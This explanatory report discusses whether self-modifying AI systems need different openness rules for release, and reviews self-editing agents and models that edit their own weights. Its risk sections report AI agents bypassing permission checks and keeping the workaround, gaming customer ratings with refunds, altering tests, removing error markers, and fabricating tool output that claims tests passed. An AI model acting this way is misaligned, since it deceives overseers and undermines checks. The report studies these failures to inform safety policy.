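# Should AI systems that can modify their own code be released under different openness rules?

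## What do open release and self-modification mean?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to the program, the stored instructions or the model that it runs on. Most AI systems stay as they were released until somebody replaces them. Researchers have recently built agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) that rewrite their own program code. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that became more accurate by changing its own weights, the numbers inside it. The researchers started from a model that anyone can download.

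The policy question is whether developers should release self-modifying AI systems as freely as they release ordinary models. Both release and self-modification come in degrees. Release can range from offering a chat window to publishing the full training data, and self-modification can range from writing a line in a notes file to creating a new model.

### What a developer can release

A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists mostly of weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most agents also need a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. A company can publish any of the weights, scaffold, training code and training data while keeping the others private.

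The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows the list's order but merges the last two levels and adds a row for the scaffold. "Fine-tuning" means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | What an outsider can inspect | What the developer can take back |
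|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Only what the company chooses to report | Everything |
| A chat application | Type requests | Answers | Access, at any time |
| Access for other software (an API) | Build the model into new products | Answers, in bulk | Access, at any time |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Train a variant on the company's servers | The variant's answers | Access to the model and the variant |
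| Scaffold code | Run and rewrite the agent program | Its tools, instructions and work loop | No copy that someone has saved |
| Weights | Run, retrain, edit and share the model; undo its safety training | The numbers, and the model's internal activity as it runs | No copy that someone has saved |
| Weights, training code and data | Repeat or change the training, given enough computing power | How the model came to be as it is | No copy that someone has saved |

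The main step in opening a model is letting others download it from the company's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers who host a model can update its safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for abuse or shut the model down. They can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their own pages, which stops many casual misusers but leaves copies elsewhere untouched. A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as one-directional, since a company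 can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most don't meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. As well as the weights, the developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot legally share, but must describe it. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licence restricts use and Meta has not published the training code.

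The weaker standard, releasing only the weights, is the relevant one for self-modification. Letting a model rewrite itself requires the weights, or just a scaffold, but not the original training data. Most of what a weights-only release omits is material that would help outsiders understand where the model's behaviour came from, so the release helps people change the model more than it helps them explain it.

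People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hardware costs. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Anyone with a personal computer can therefore run small models, but running large ones requires a lot of money or a cloud account.

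### What a system can modify

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of instructions $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$ (the code that determines the next step and restricts what the agent may do). Self-modification occurs when the agent itself causes a lasting change to any of these. Ren and colleagues use a separate symbol for the temporary state of a task, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, because the agent discards it when the task ends. A chatbot that corrects its own mistake in the next sentence has therefore not modified itself.

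The lightest form of self-modification is a change to stored notes and instructions. During development of its model M2.7, the Chinese AI company MiniMax let the model update its own memory and write dozens of "skills", which are reusable procedures that the scaffold can call up for later tasks. Such changes usually sit in files that a person can open, read and delete.

The next kind of self-modification is editing the scaffold's code. MiniMax had an internal version of M2.7 work on a programming scaffold for more than 100 rounds without human involvement. In each round, the model studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the code, ran the tests, and kept or reverted the change. Among other things, it added a check for whether the agent was stuck in a loop. Performance on the company's internal tests rose by 30%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, also edits its own code and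 keeps an archive of the variants.

A system can also change its weights through training. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a language model used feedback from its tasks to decide how to update its own weights. The model chose the method, but a standard training algorithm computed the new weights. A model can also edit its weights directly, without such an algorithm. Fan and colleagues studied a model, Qwen3.5 27B, that wrote code to put new values into its own weights.

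In the furthest form of self-modification, an AI system does the research and engineering that produce a successor model (automated AI research, for short). MiniMax reports that its model M2.7 handles 30–50% of the workflow of one of the company's research teams, whose experiments feed into the next generation of models. "Self" is a loose term here, because the change is to the lineage, the chain of versions that descend from one another, and the old model need not change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states in a footnote that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural and carries no philosophical weight.

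Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, separate what a system can change from how long the change lasts and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention. They observe that these need not rise together, which is a reason not to read this scale as a ranking by danger with notes at the harmless end. An agent that edits only its notes changes a small part of itself, but if it does so all day and nobody reads them, the loop runs with almost no outside intervention. When researchers at a laboratory approve every step towards a successor model, much more of the system can change, but people are involved throughout. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are typically quicker to make and easier to reverse than weight changes, which affect the model's behaviour as a whole.

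### One download, two kinds of system

A weights file does not modify itself. MiniMax, for example, publishes M2.7's weights on Hugging Face and recommends ordinary serving software for running them. The software loads the weights, takes in requests and returns text, and nothing the model writes alters the file on disk. Someone who follows MiniMax's instructions therefore gets a model that changes only when a person changes it.

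Someone else can download the same file and put it inside a scaffold with a memory folder, permission to edit the scaffold's own source code, and a routine that restarts the agent from the edited version. That person now has a self-modifying system, much like the one MiniMax ran internally. Whether a system can modify itself depends on the scaffold and permissions, which determine what the model may write to and whether anything loads what it wrote. Self-edited weights also depend on permissions. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B, whose weights are otherwise fixed, write access to most of them but blocked some parts, including the output layer.

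The two scales therefore interact. A customer with only API access can already build an agent that rewrites its own notes and scaffold, because both are on the customer's side, but the company keeps the weights and can cut the agent off. Fine-tuning through the API also lets the customer change the weights by training, on the company's machines and where the company can see it. With open weights, users can also edit the weights directly, and the company can no longer monitor or stop changes at any level. "Releasing a self-modifying system" may mean publishing a scaffold that rewrites itself, the weights of a model that is good at such rewriting, or both as a working package. It is far from obvious where the law could draw a line among these.

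### Recursive self-improvement

A system that modifies itself may not improve, and may even get worse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed three levels in 2015, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates them. Plain self-modification changes code without necessarily improving anything, as when a computer virus rewrites itself. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself, so each gain can lead to more.

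Recursive self-improvement here means a process in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one in turn. A single self-edit does not qualify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, every session restarted from the original weights, so an edited model never wrote the next edit, and they call the result only a first step toward the loop. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a set-up in which the edited model does write the next edit. *Self-WSP* (2026) does too, using a very small model of 0.8 billion parameters (weights), but many of the edits that the model kept made it worse, which shows that a loop can be recursive without reliably improving the model.

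Recursive self-improvement does not require a program that rewrites itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it can occur across a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy" recursive self-improvement, where AI researchers replace human ones and build better AI, from a "hard" kind, where an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which sorted 1,250 papers, criticizes the field's many "self-" words for hiding enormous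 differences in ambition and risk.

The choice of term determines which systems a rule covers. A rule about recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense would have covered no systems when the company wrote about it, while a rule about self-modification would cover every assistant that keeps a notes file.

### The question, and three answers

Any release of a capable model carries some risk, so the useful measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

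$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{world with the release}) - R(\text{world without it})$$

If people can already assemble an equally able self-modifying agent from free parts, releasing one more adds little risk. Measuring added risk this way has a known weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions can compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point, each passes a two-point limit, but together they raise the chance by ten points, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues argue that an evaluator should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could turn it into, not by how it behaves as shipped. A self-modifying system may make some of those changes itself.

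Suppose two systems are equally capable on the day of release, but only one comes with the means to make lasting changes to itself. The question is whether that system should face different conditions before its developer may publish the weights, the scaffold or both. These conditions could come from a law or from a company's own policy. They might be extra tests, outside approval, a refusal to publish, or a staged release, which widens access in steps with checks before each one.

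One possible answer is that the same rules should apply to AI systems whether or not they can modify their own code. On this view, self-modification is one more thing that people can do with a model, and a special rule would single out a feature that anyone can give an open-weight model by adding a scaffold.

Another view is that any self-modifying system should face stricter rules simply because it can modify its own code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* leans toward this view. Its team sees broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement "require a new kind of oversight", but no consensus on what kind.

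The remaining approach is to set rules by how capable a system is, regardless of how it became capable. Tse and colleagues want the heaviest testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter testing for those well below. They point to GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and was finally released with full weights. Self-modification would matter under this approach only to the extent that it made a system more capable, although Tse and colleagues also want developers to re-test a model after any material change to its tool use or agent capabilities.

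The last two answers differ most clearly at the extremes. A rule based on mechanism would place special restrictions on a 0.8-billion-parameter model that edits its own weights, often for the worse, and almost none on a frontier model that does not modify itself. A rule based on capability would do the reverse.

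## How do systems that rewrite themselves work, and how far have they got?

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The strictest rule comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only once it has a mathematical proof that the rewrite will pay off. Alongside its ordinary work, the program searches for proofs of the form

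$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to the new code now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep the old code and go on searching}]$$

Here $U$ ("utility") is the total reward that the designers want the program to collect, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. A program that keeps its old code might still find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This is harder than showing that the new code is better than the old.

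The proof requirement makes the design impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the underlying model was trained and on the task. A proof that the tool helps would need an exact description of both, and nobody has one for a large language model. Better theorem provers would not help much without a precise statement to prove.

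Researchers also built self-modifying programs that did not rely on proofs. EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s, generated and rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others used a method that undid earlier self-modifications unless the program had collected reward faster since making them. Such systems had to search through huge numbers of low-level code changes or raw weights, most of them useless. Language models reduce that search because they can read a record of a failure and suggest a sensible repair.

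### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. A run begins with a single simple agent, made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, did the self-editing, and its weights never changed. Each of the 80 rounds then had four steps.

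1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores have better odds, and so do agents with few working children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. **Let it edit its own code.** The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature. It then receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own source code as the code to change.
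3. **Test the child.** The child first attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets a larger set, and on one of the two benchmarks the best performers go on to 200 tasks.
4. **Keep it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent.

The fourth step is deliberately lenient because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a single bad edit made all later progress harder.

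The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. The best agent solved 50.0% of these tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits behind these gains were ones a good engineer might make. They let the agent view part of a file instead of the whole file, replace one passage without rewriting everything around it, and try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

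A separate comparison tested whether the process was recursive. In that version the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents never got to make the next improvement. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is fairly direct evidence that the better agents were also better at making agents, and so that the Darwin Gödel Machine shows repeated improvement. However, the agents could not change the procedure that chooses parents and manages the archive. They also could not change the model, and Zhang and colleagues accept that its abilities limit what the scaffold can achieve.

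Every agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with strict time limits, restricted network access and no way to alter the host computer. The researchers also monitored the code changes, and the archive recorded which version came from which. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents, although in a side experiment one version removed the markers meant to reveal its errors. They published the code, but planned to leave out any component that gives an agent elevated access to a computer. They also planned to switch sandboxing on by default, though anyone who downloads the code can switch it off.

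### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from one agent's record on one task, usually a recent failure. That is thin evidence. The agent may have failed because of a real weakness in its scaffold, or because of something peculiar to that task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, published in August, keep the archive but give the agent better evidence before it edits itself. Their system chooses among three kinds of edit:

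- a "clonal mutation" uses a single failure, as before;
- a "reaction-norm mutation" compares the same agent's attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness that recurs;
- a "cross-lineage hybridization" compares two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task, so that the one that failed can learn from the other.

In hybridization, a failing agent reads another agent's attempt, works out what the other did differently, and writes its own version of the useful technique rather than copying the code. In one run, an agent learned to match exactly the names, values and error messages that a task's tests expected. One of its descendants passed this technique to a separate branch that kept failing an exercise about chess queens, and the resulting child agent solved it.

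A small mathematical model explains why comparisons should help. Suppose that a scaffold has $L$ parts, and that each task needs $k$ of them to work. If an agent fails because one part is faulty, a single failure leaves $k$ suspects, so an edit aimed at one of them at random hits the fault with probability $1/k$. If the same fault also causes a second failure, the suspects are only the parts that both tasks need. Their average number is

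$$1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{L-1}$$

With $L = 100$ and $k = 5$, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, the average number of suspects falls from 5 to about 1.2, and the chance of aiming at the real fault rises from 20% to at least 86%. This is a best case because it assumes that the two failures share a cause and that the model can spot it. Liu and colleagues only simulated advantages of up to a factor of two.

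On Polyglot, scaffold edits alone raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 50.8% to 93.3%. That is higher than the public leaderboard score of GPT-5, a much larger closed model that OpenAI released in 2025. Liu and colleagues then used the finished scaffold, unchanged, with a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%.

### Did the agents practise on the test?

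They did in part, and the two Polyglot figures for Qwen also come from different sets of tasks. The 50.8% is a score on the 60 tasks that the system used during its evolution. The 93.3% is a score on all 225 tasks, including those 60. On the 60 alone, the final score was 93.2%.

The overlap can't explain the result. The final agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks. Even if those included all 60 practice tasks, it solved 150 of the other 165, or 91%. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 95% on tasks that played no part in the evolution. The size of the improvement on those other tasks is uncertain, because the starting score covers only the practice set. Polyglot is also public, so the models may have seen its exercises in training, and this calculation can't correct for that.

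Testing the Darwin Gödel Machine on tasks that had also guided its evolution inflated its scores. On 50 such tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but its final score on the full benchmark was 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The rise to 50.0% on SWE-bench has no similar correction, because it was measured on tasks that also helped to select the agents.

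Tests on a different benchmark are cleaner, and both systems have some.

| System | Evolved on | Tested on | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 41.7% | 55.0% |

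All four scores rise, so the systems learned something general about programming. But most of the gains are much smaller than those on the home benchmark, and the gains in the last two rows amount to six and eight more tasks solved. An agent that improves sharply on short exercises has not improved as much at repairing large software projects.

The Mendel results also rest on few runs. Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier refinement of the Darwin design that bases each edit on a single failure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% on the 60 Polyglot tasks, while their system reached 74.6% with hybridization switched off and the other new kind of edit kept. A useful extra kind of edit is unlikely to make the system worse, so the three-point difference is probably noise. The full system's 15-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is harder to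 dismiss, but confirming it would take repeated runs, and the researchers could not afford many.

A university group can pay for runs of these systems. A Darwin run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call significant fees for access to commercial models. A Mendel run on Polyglot, with 24 self-edits and 200 task attempts, took about 40 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 320 processor-hours. Mendel's SWE-bench run took about 96 hours on the same hardware. Others can benefit without repeating a run, because the finished scaffold is a set of files that works with other models. On SWE-bench, the scaffold Darwin evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, and the Mendel scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.0% to 75.0%. Publishing an evolved scaffold can therefore make models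 more capable even if their developers had no part in the work.

It is less clear which models are good at improving their own scaffolds. Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in programming but reasons less well. It ended at 41.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 78.3% for the smaller general model. They conclude that diagnosing a failure matters more than writing the code. The figures support this only weakly, because the programming model started far lower and gained 8.4 points, compared with 10.0 for the general model.

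### Changing the weights

None of the gains so far involved changing the model's weights. Training is the usual way to change them. In SEAL (short for "self-adapting language models"), a method from 2025, a model writes its own training examples and picks settings for the training run. A standard algorithm then computes how each weight should change to fit those examples. Fan and colleagues point out that SEAL calls the generated data and settings "self-edits" even though the model never changes a weight itself, and that the model first needs a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write them well.

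Direct editing of weights came in November 2026, at first with one model editing another. On 2 November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to repeat itself until it hit its length limit. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in two of the small model's layers and corrected it by changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

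The small model already had most of the ability reflected in its higher score. Root.cz's Czech report *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* also attributes the improvement mainly to removing an existing fault. The MIT team found no significant gain when they tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely got stuck, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that an edit could remove. This was not self-modification, because a strong model was repairing a weak one.

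### A model that edits its own weights

Later that month, Fan and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3.5 27B try to repair itself by editing its own weights in sessions of about three hours. The model first received its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. These showed that nearly all of its finished answers were right, and that it lost most of its marks on answers that ran out of space.

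In each turn, the model could write code that read or changed the weights, run the edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems, or inspect its own hidden states (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text). It was allowed 20 runs of the network and 200 runs of code. The software blocked every form of training, so each new weight value had to come from code the model wrote. The edits applied to a copy used in the tests, and the model that did the reasoning stayed the same throughout the session.

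One kind of edit recurs in these sessions. The model compares its hidden states on answers that finish with those on answers that don't, and takes the direction $u$ in which they differ. It then changes a weight matrix $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

which removes a share $\alpha$ of whatever the matrix writes along that direction. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the edit weakens the signal by 5%. One session used $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong.

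Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it once on 256 reserved problems that the session could not access. The model saw the result and chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 further problems, with eight answers per problem. The unedited model scored 57.2%.

| Session | The model's edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Decision | Score on 490 unseen problems |
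|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one timing parameter in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in the last layer | +6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept none | No check | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Changed a decay rate in 1 layer | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Changed a decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Raised the timing parameter slightly in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

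The improvements in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be chance, but the one in session 1 could easily be. It is also a good sign that the model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions, having found nothing worth keeping. But the check on reserved problems was a crude guide. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, though the first turned out to be worth half a point and the second 6.6 points.

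As in the MIT experiment, most of the model's gain came from recovering marks it had been losing because its answers ran out of space. After the edit in session 8, the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. This is a real improvement, since it requires nothing extra per answer, but it is not evidence that a model can write new knowledge into itself this way.

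The gains also do not build on one another, because every session began from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%. But the sessions differed only in a random seed, and if session 8 had come first, the same rule would have raised accuracy to 63.8% and then lowered it.

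The 27B model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong random noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each of the main output matrices, and found one matrix with a ratio of 1,397, while no other exceeded 163. It capped the extreme values in that matrix, but also capped values in 19 healthy ones. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Repairing only the matrix with the highest ratio would have brought the copy to 55.0%.

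Smaller models from the same family failed at both jobs. Nine in ten of the 2B (two billion weights) model's attempts to run code ended in errors, and at one point its output described it as a text model with no actual weights to edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In 17 tests the edited version solved nothing, but the model kept adding edits until nearly the end, when it withdrew them all. The 9B model submitted its edit, which cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

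Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The repair task supports this reasonably well, because all four sizes faced the same kind of damage under nearly the same conditions. The comparison is less even for self-improvement. Each smaller model had one complete session, with a limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in its session at that limit. Its successes came from sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where tests were faster and it could run more of them. The smaller models had no complete session at that lower limit.

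The sessions that produced the largest gains each took only a few hours on a single graphics processor. Anyone who has the weights and can run a model of this size can probably try the same thing.

### The larger loop inside companies

AI companies run a slower loop, involving far more people and computers, in which existing models help to build the next ones. MiniMax's M2.7 took part by improving a programming scaffold, as described earlier, and by doing some of a research team's work. The scaffold work was the same kind of repeated improvement as in the Gödel machines, since each round started from the code left by earlier rounds. The reported 30% gain comes from the company's own tests and, unlike the Darwin and Mendel results, has no published comparison on unfamiliar tasks. MiniMax also reports that the model handles 30–50% of one research team's workflow, but this figure measures how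 the team divides its work, not how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is. A model could do half of the tasks and save little time if the other half caused most of the delay.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the strongest evidence so far that the larger loop has an effect. Outsiders can't examine much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

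The estimate describes repeated improvement across a lineage of models, in which models assist with research that leads to better models, which can then assist with more. People still direct the work, so this is not a system improving itself alone. To be self-reinforcing in Yampolskiy's strong sense, the process would have to keep speeding up as the models get better, and a single comparison between two periods can show only that it has sped up once. How much a shortage of computer chips would slow the process is also disputed.

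This larger loop can produce an ordinary fixed model, such as M2.7. A release rule based only on whether the downloaded model changes itself would not cover the part of the loop that METR found to be speeding up.

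## How do the risks of a self-modifying system differ from those of a fixed model?

A fixed model may be biased, error-prone or easy to trick, but its faults stay the same after release. A self-modifying system can introduce new faults as it works, and later versions inherit them. A safety test therefore covers only the version tested. Because the system optimises a score, it may weaken anything that lowers that score. It can also become more capable after release without new training. When it causes harm, it may be unclear which version was responsible and who made that version.

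Much of the evidence comes from research on "misevolution". *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, even without an attacker.

### Bad edits persist

Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that bypass a permission check with the same workaround. One finishes its task and keeps nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score, and uses the skill again in later jobs. If someone then trains a new model on the records of those jobs, that model may also learn the shortcut, and deleting the original skill will not remove it from the new model. Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine, say that self-modifying systems have a different risk profile from static ones because of this kind of inheritance.

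Shao and colleagues tested how often agents save something dangerous, using 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent could write a tool for it and save the tool. The second contained a trap, such as an archive built to write files where it shouldn't. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The saved tool was at fault in 34.5% of all tests. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. An agent with no saved tools could also be careless, so the 65.5% figure overstates the inheritance problem.

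An agent can also learn a lasting bad habit from a single event. In another experiment, a customer-service agent kept a memory of 100 rounds of simulated conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A fixed model might have granted the same refund, but the rating would not have made it grant more.

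### A safety test covers one version

Tests done before release stay informative about a fixed model for as long as people use it, but a self-modifying system may replace the tested version of itself within days. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and store the strategies it found useful. Although the model's weights never changed, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A safety report written before the first round would have been badly out of date after the third.

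To check whether that agent was unusual, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Each agent built a memory from only harmless web or household tasks. For every new task, it looked up the three most relevant memories and added them to its instructions. All seven models became more willing to carry out harmful requests on all three benchmarks.

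With GPT-4o, adding memories raised the share of harmful browser requests carried out from 37% to 51%. Longer instructions can confuse a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with the same amount of extra description. The share was then 38%, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase. The memories recorded how to get a task done but contained almost nothing about when to stop. Adding more of them made the agents less safe, and safety was still falling in runs of over 800 steps.

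The table lists the main results. The last row, from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), is about SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trains itself on increasingly difficult tasks.

| What changed | Model or system | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, from coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
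| Memory, from harmless web tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful browser requests carried out | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Memory, from harmless web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful browser requests carried out | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Memory, from harmless household tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Harmful household requests carried out | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
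| Weights, by self-training | SEAgent | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

Fixed models can lose safety in the same way when a developer trains them further. But the developer knows when that happens and can repeat the tests. In principle, someone could also test a self-modifying system after every change. Gong and colleagues suggest comparing each version with the one before it:

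$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1}) - r(S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the system after $t$ changes and $r$ is its measured risk, with the test and conditions held constant. A positive result means the latest change made the system riskier on that test.

This takes more resources than a single test and can still miss problems. If the part of the system that generates edits also changes, it may start to produce edits that the old tests don't cover. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that stops bypassing permission checks and starts altering its test program instead, which the permission test would not detect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a single influence through the system, for example from a web page to a memory to a saved skill, because testing each part separately can miss it.

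How often to test a self-modifying system depends on how quickly its safety declines. Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained on their own data and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so occasional tests would have shown the trend. The refund agent went wrong within ten rounds, so it would have needed more frequent tests.

### Edits that serve the score

A self-modifying system keeps the changes that raise its score. This process rewards the wrong edits if a safeguard lowers the score or if the system can alter a measurement the score depends on. The clearest example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

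Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a self-modifying agent that the company helped develop, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, when none had run. Sakana AI explains that this false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

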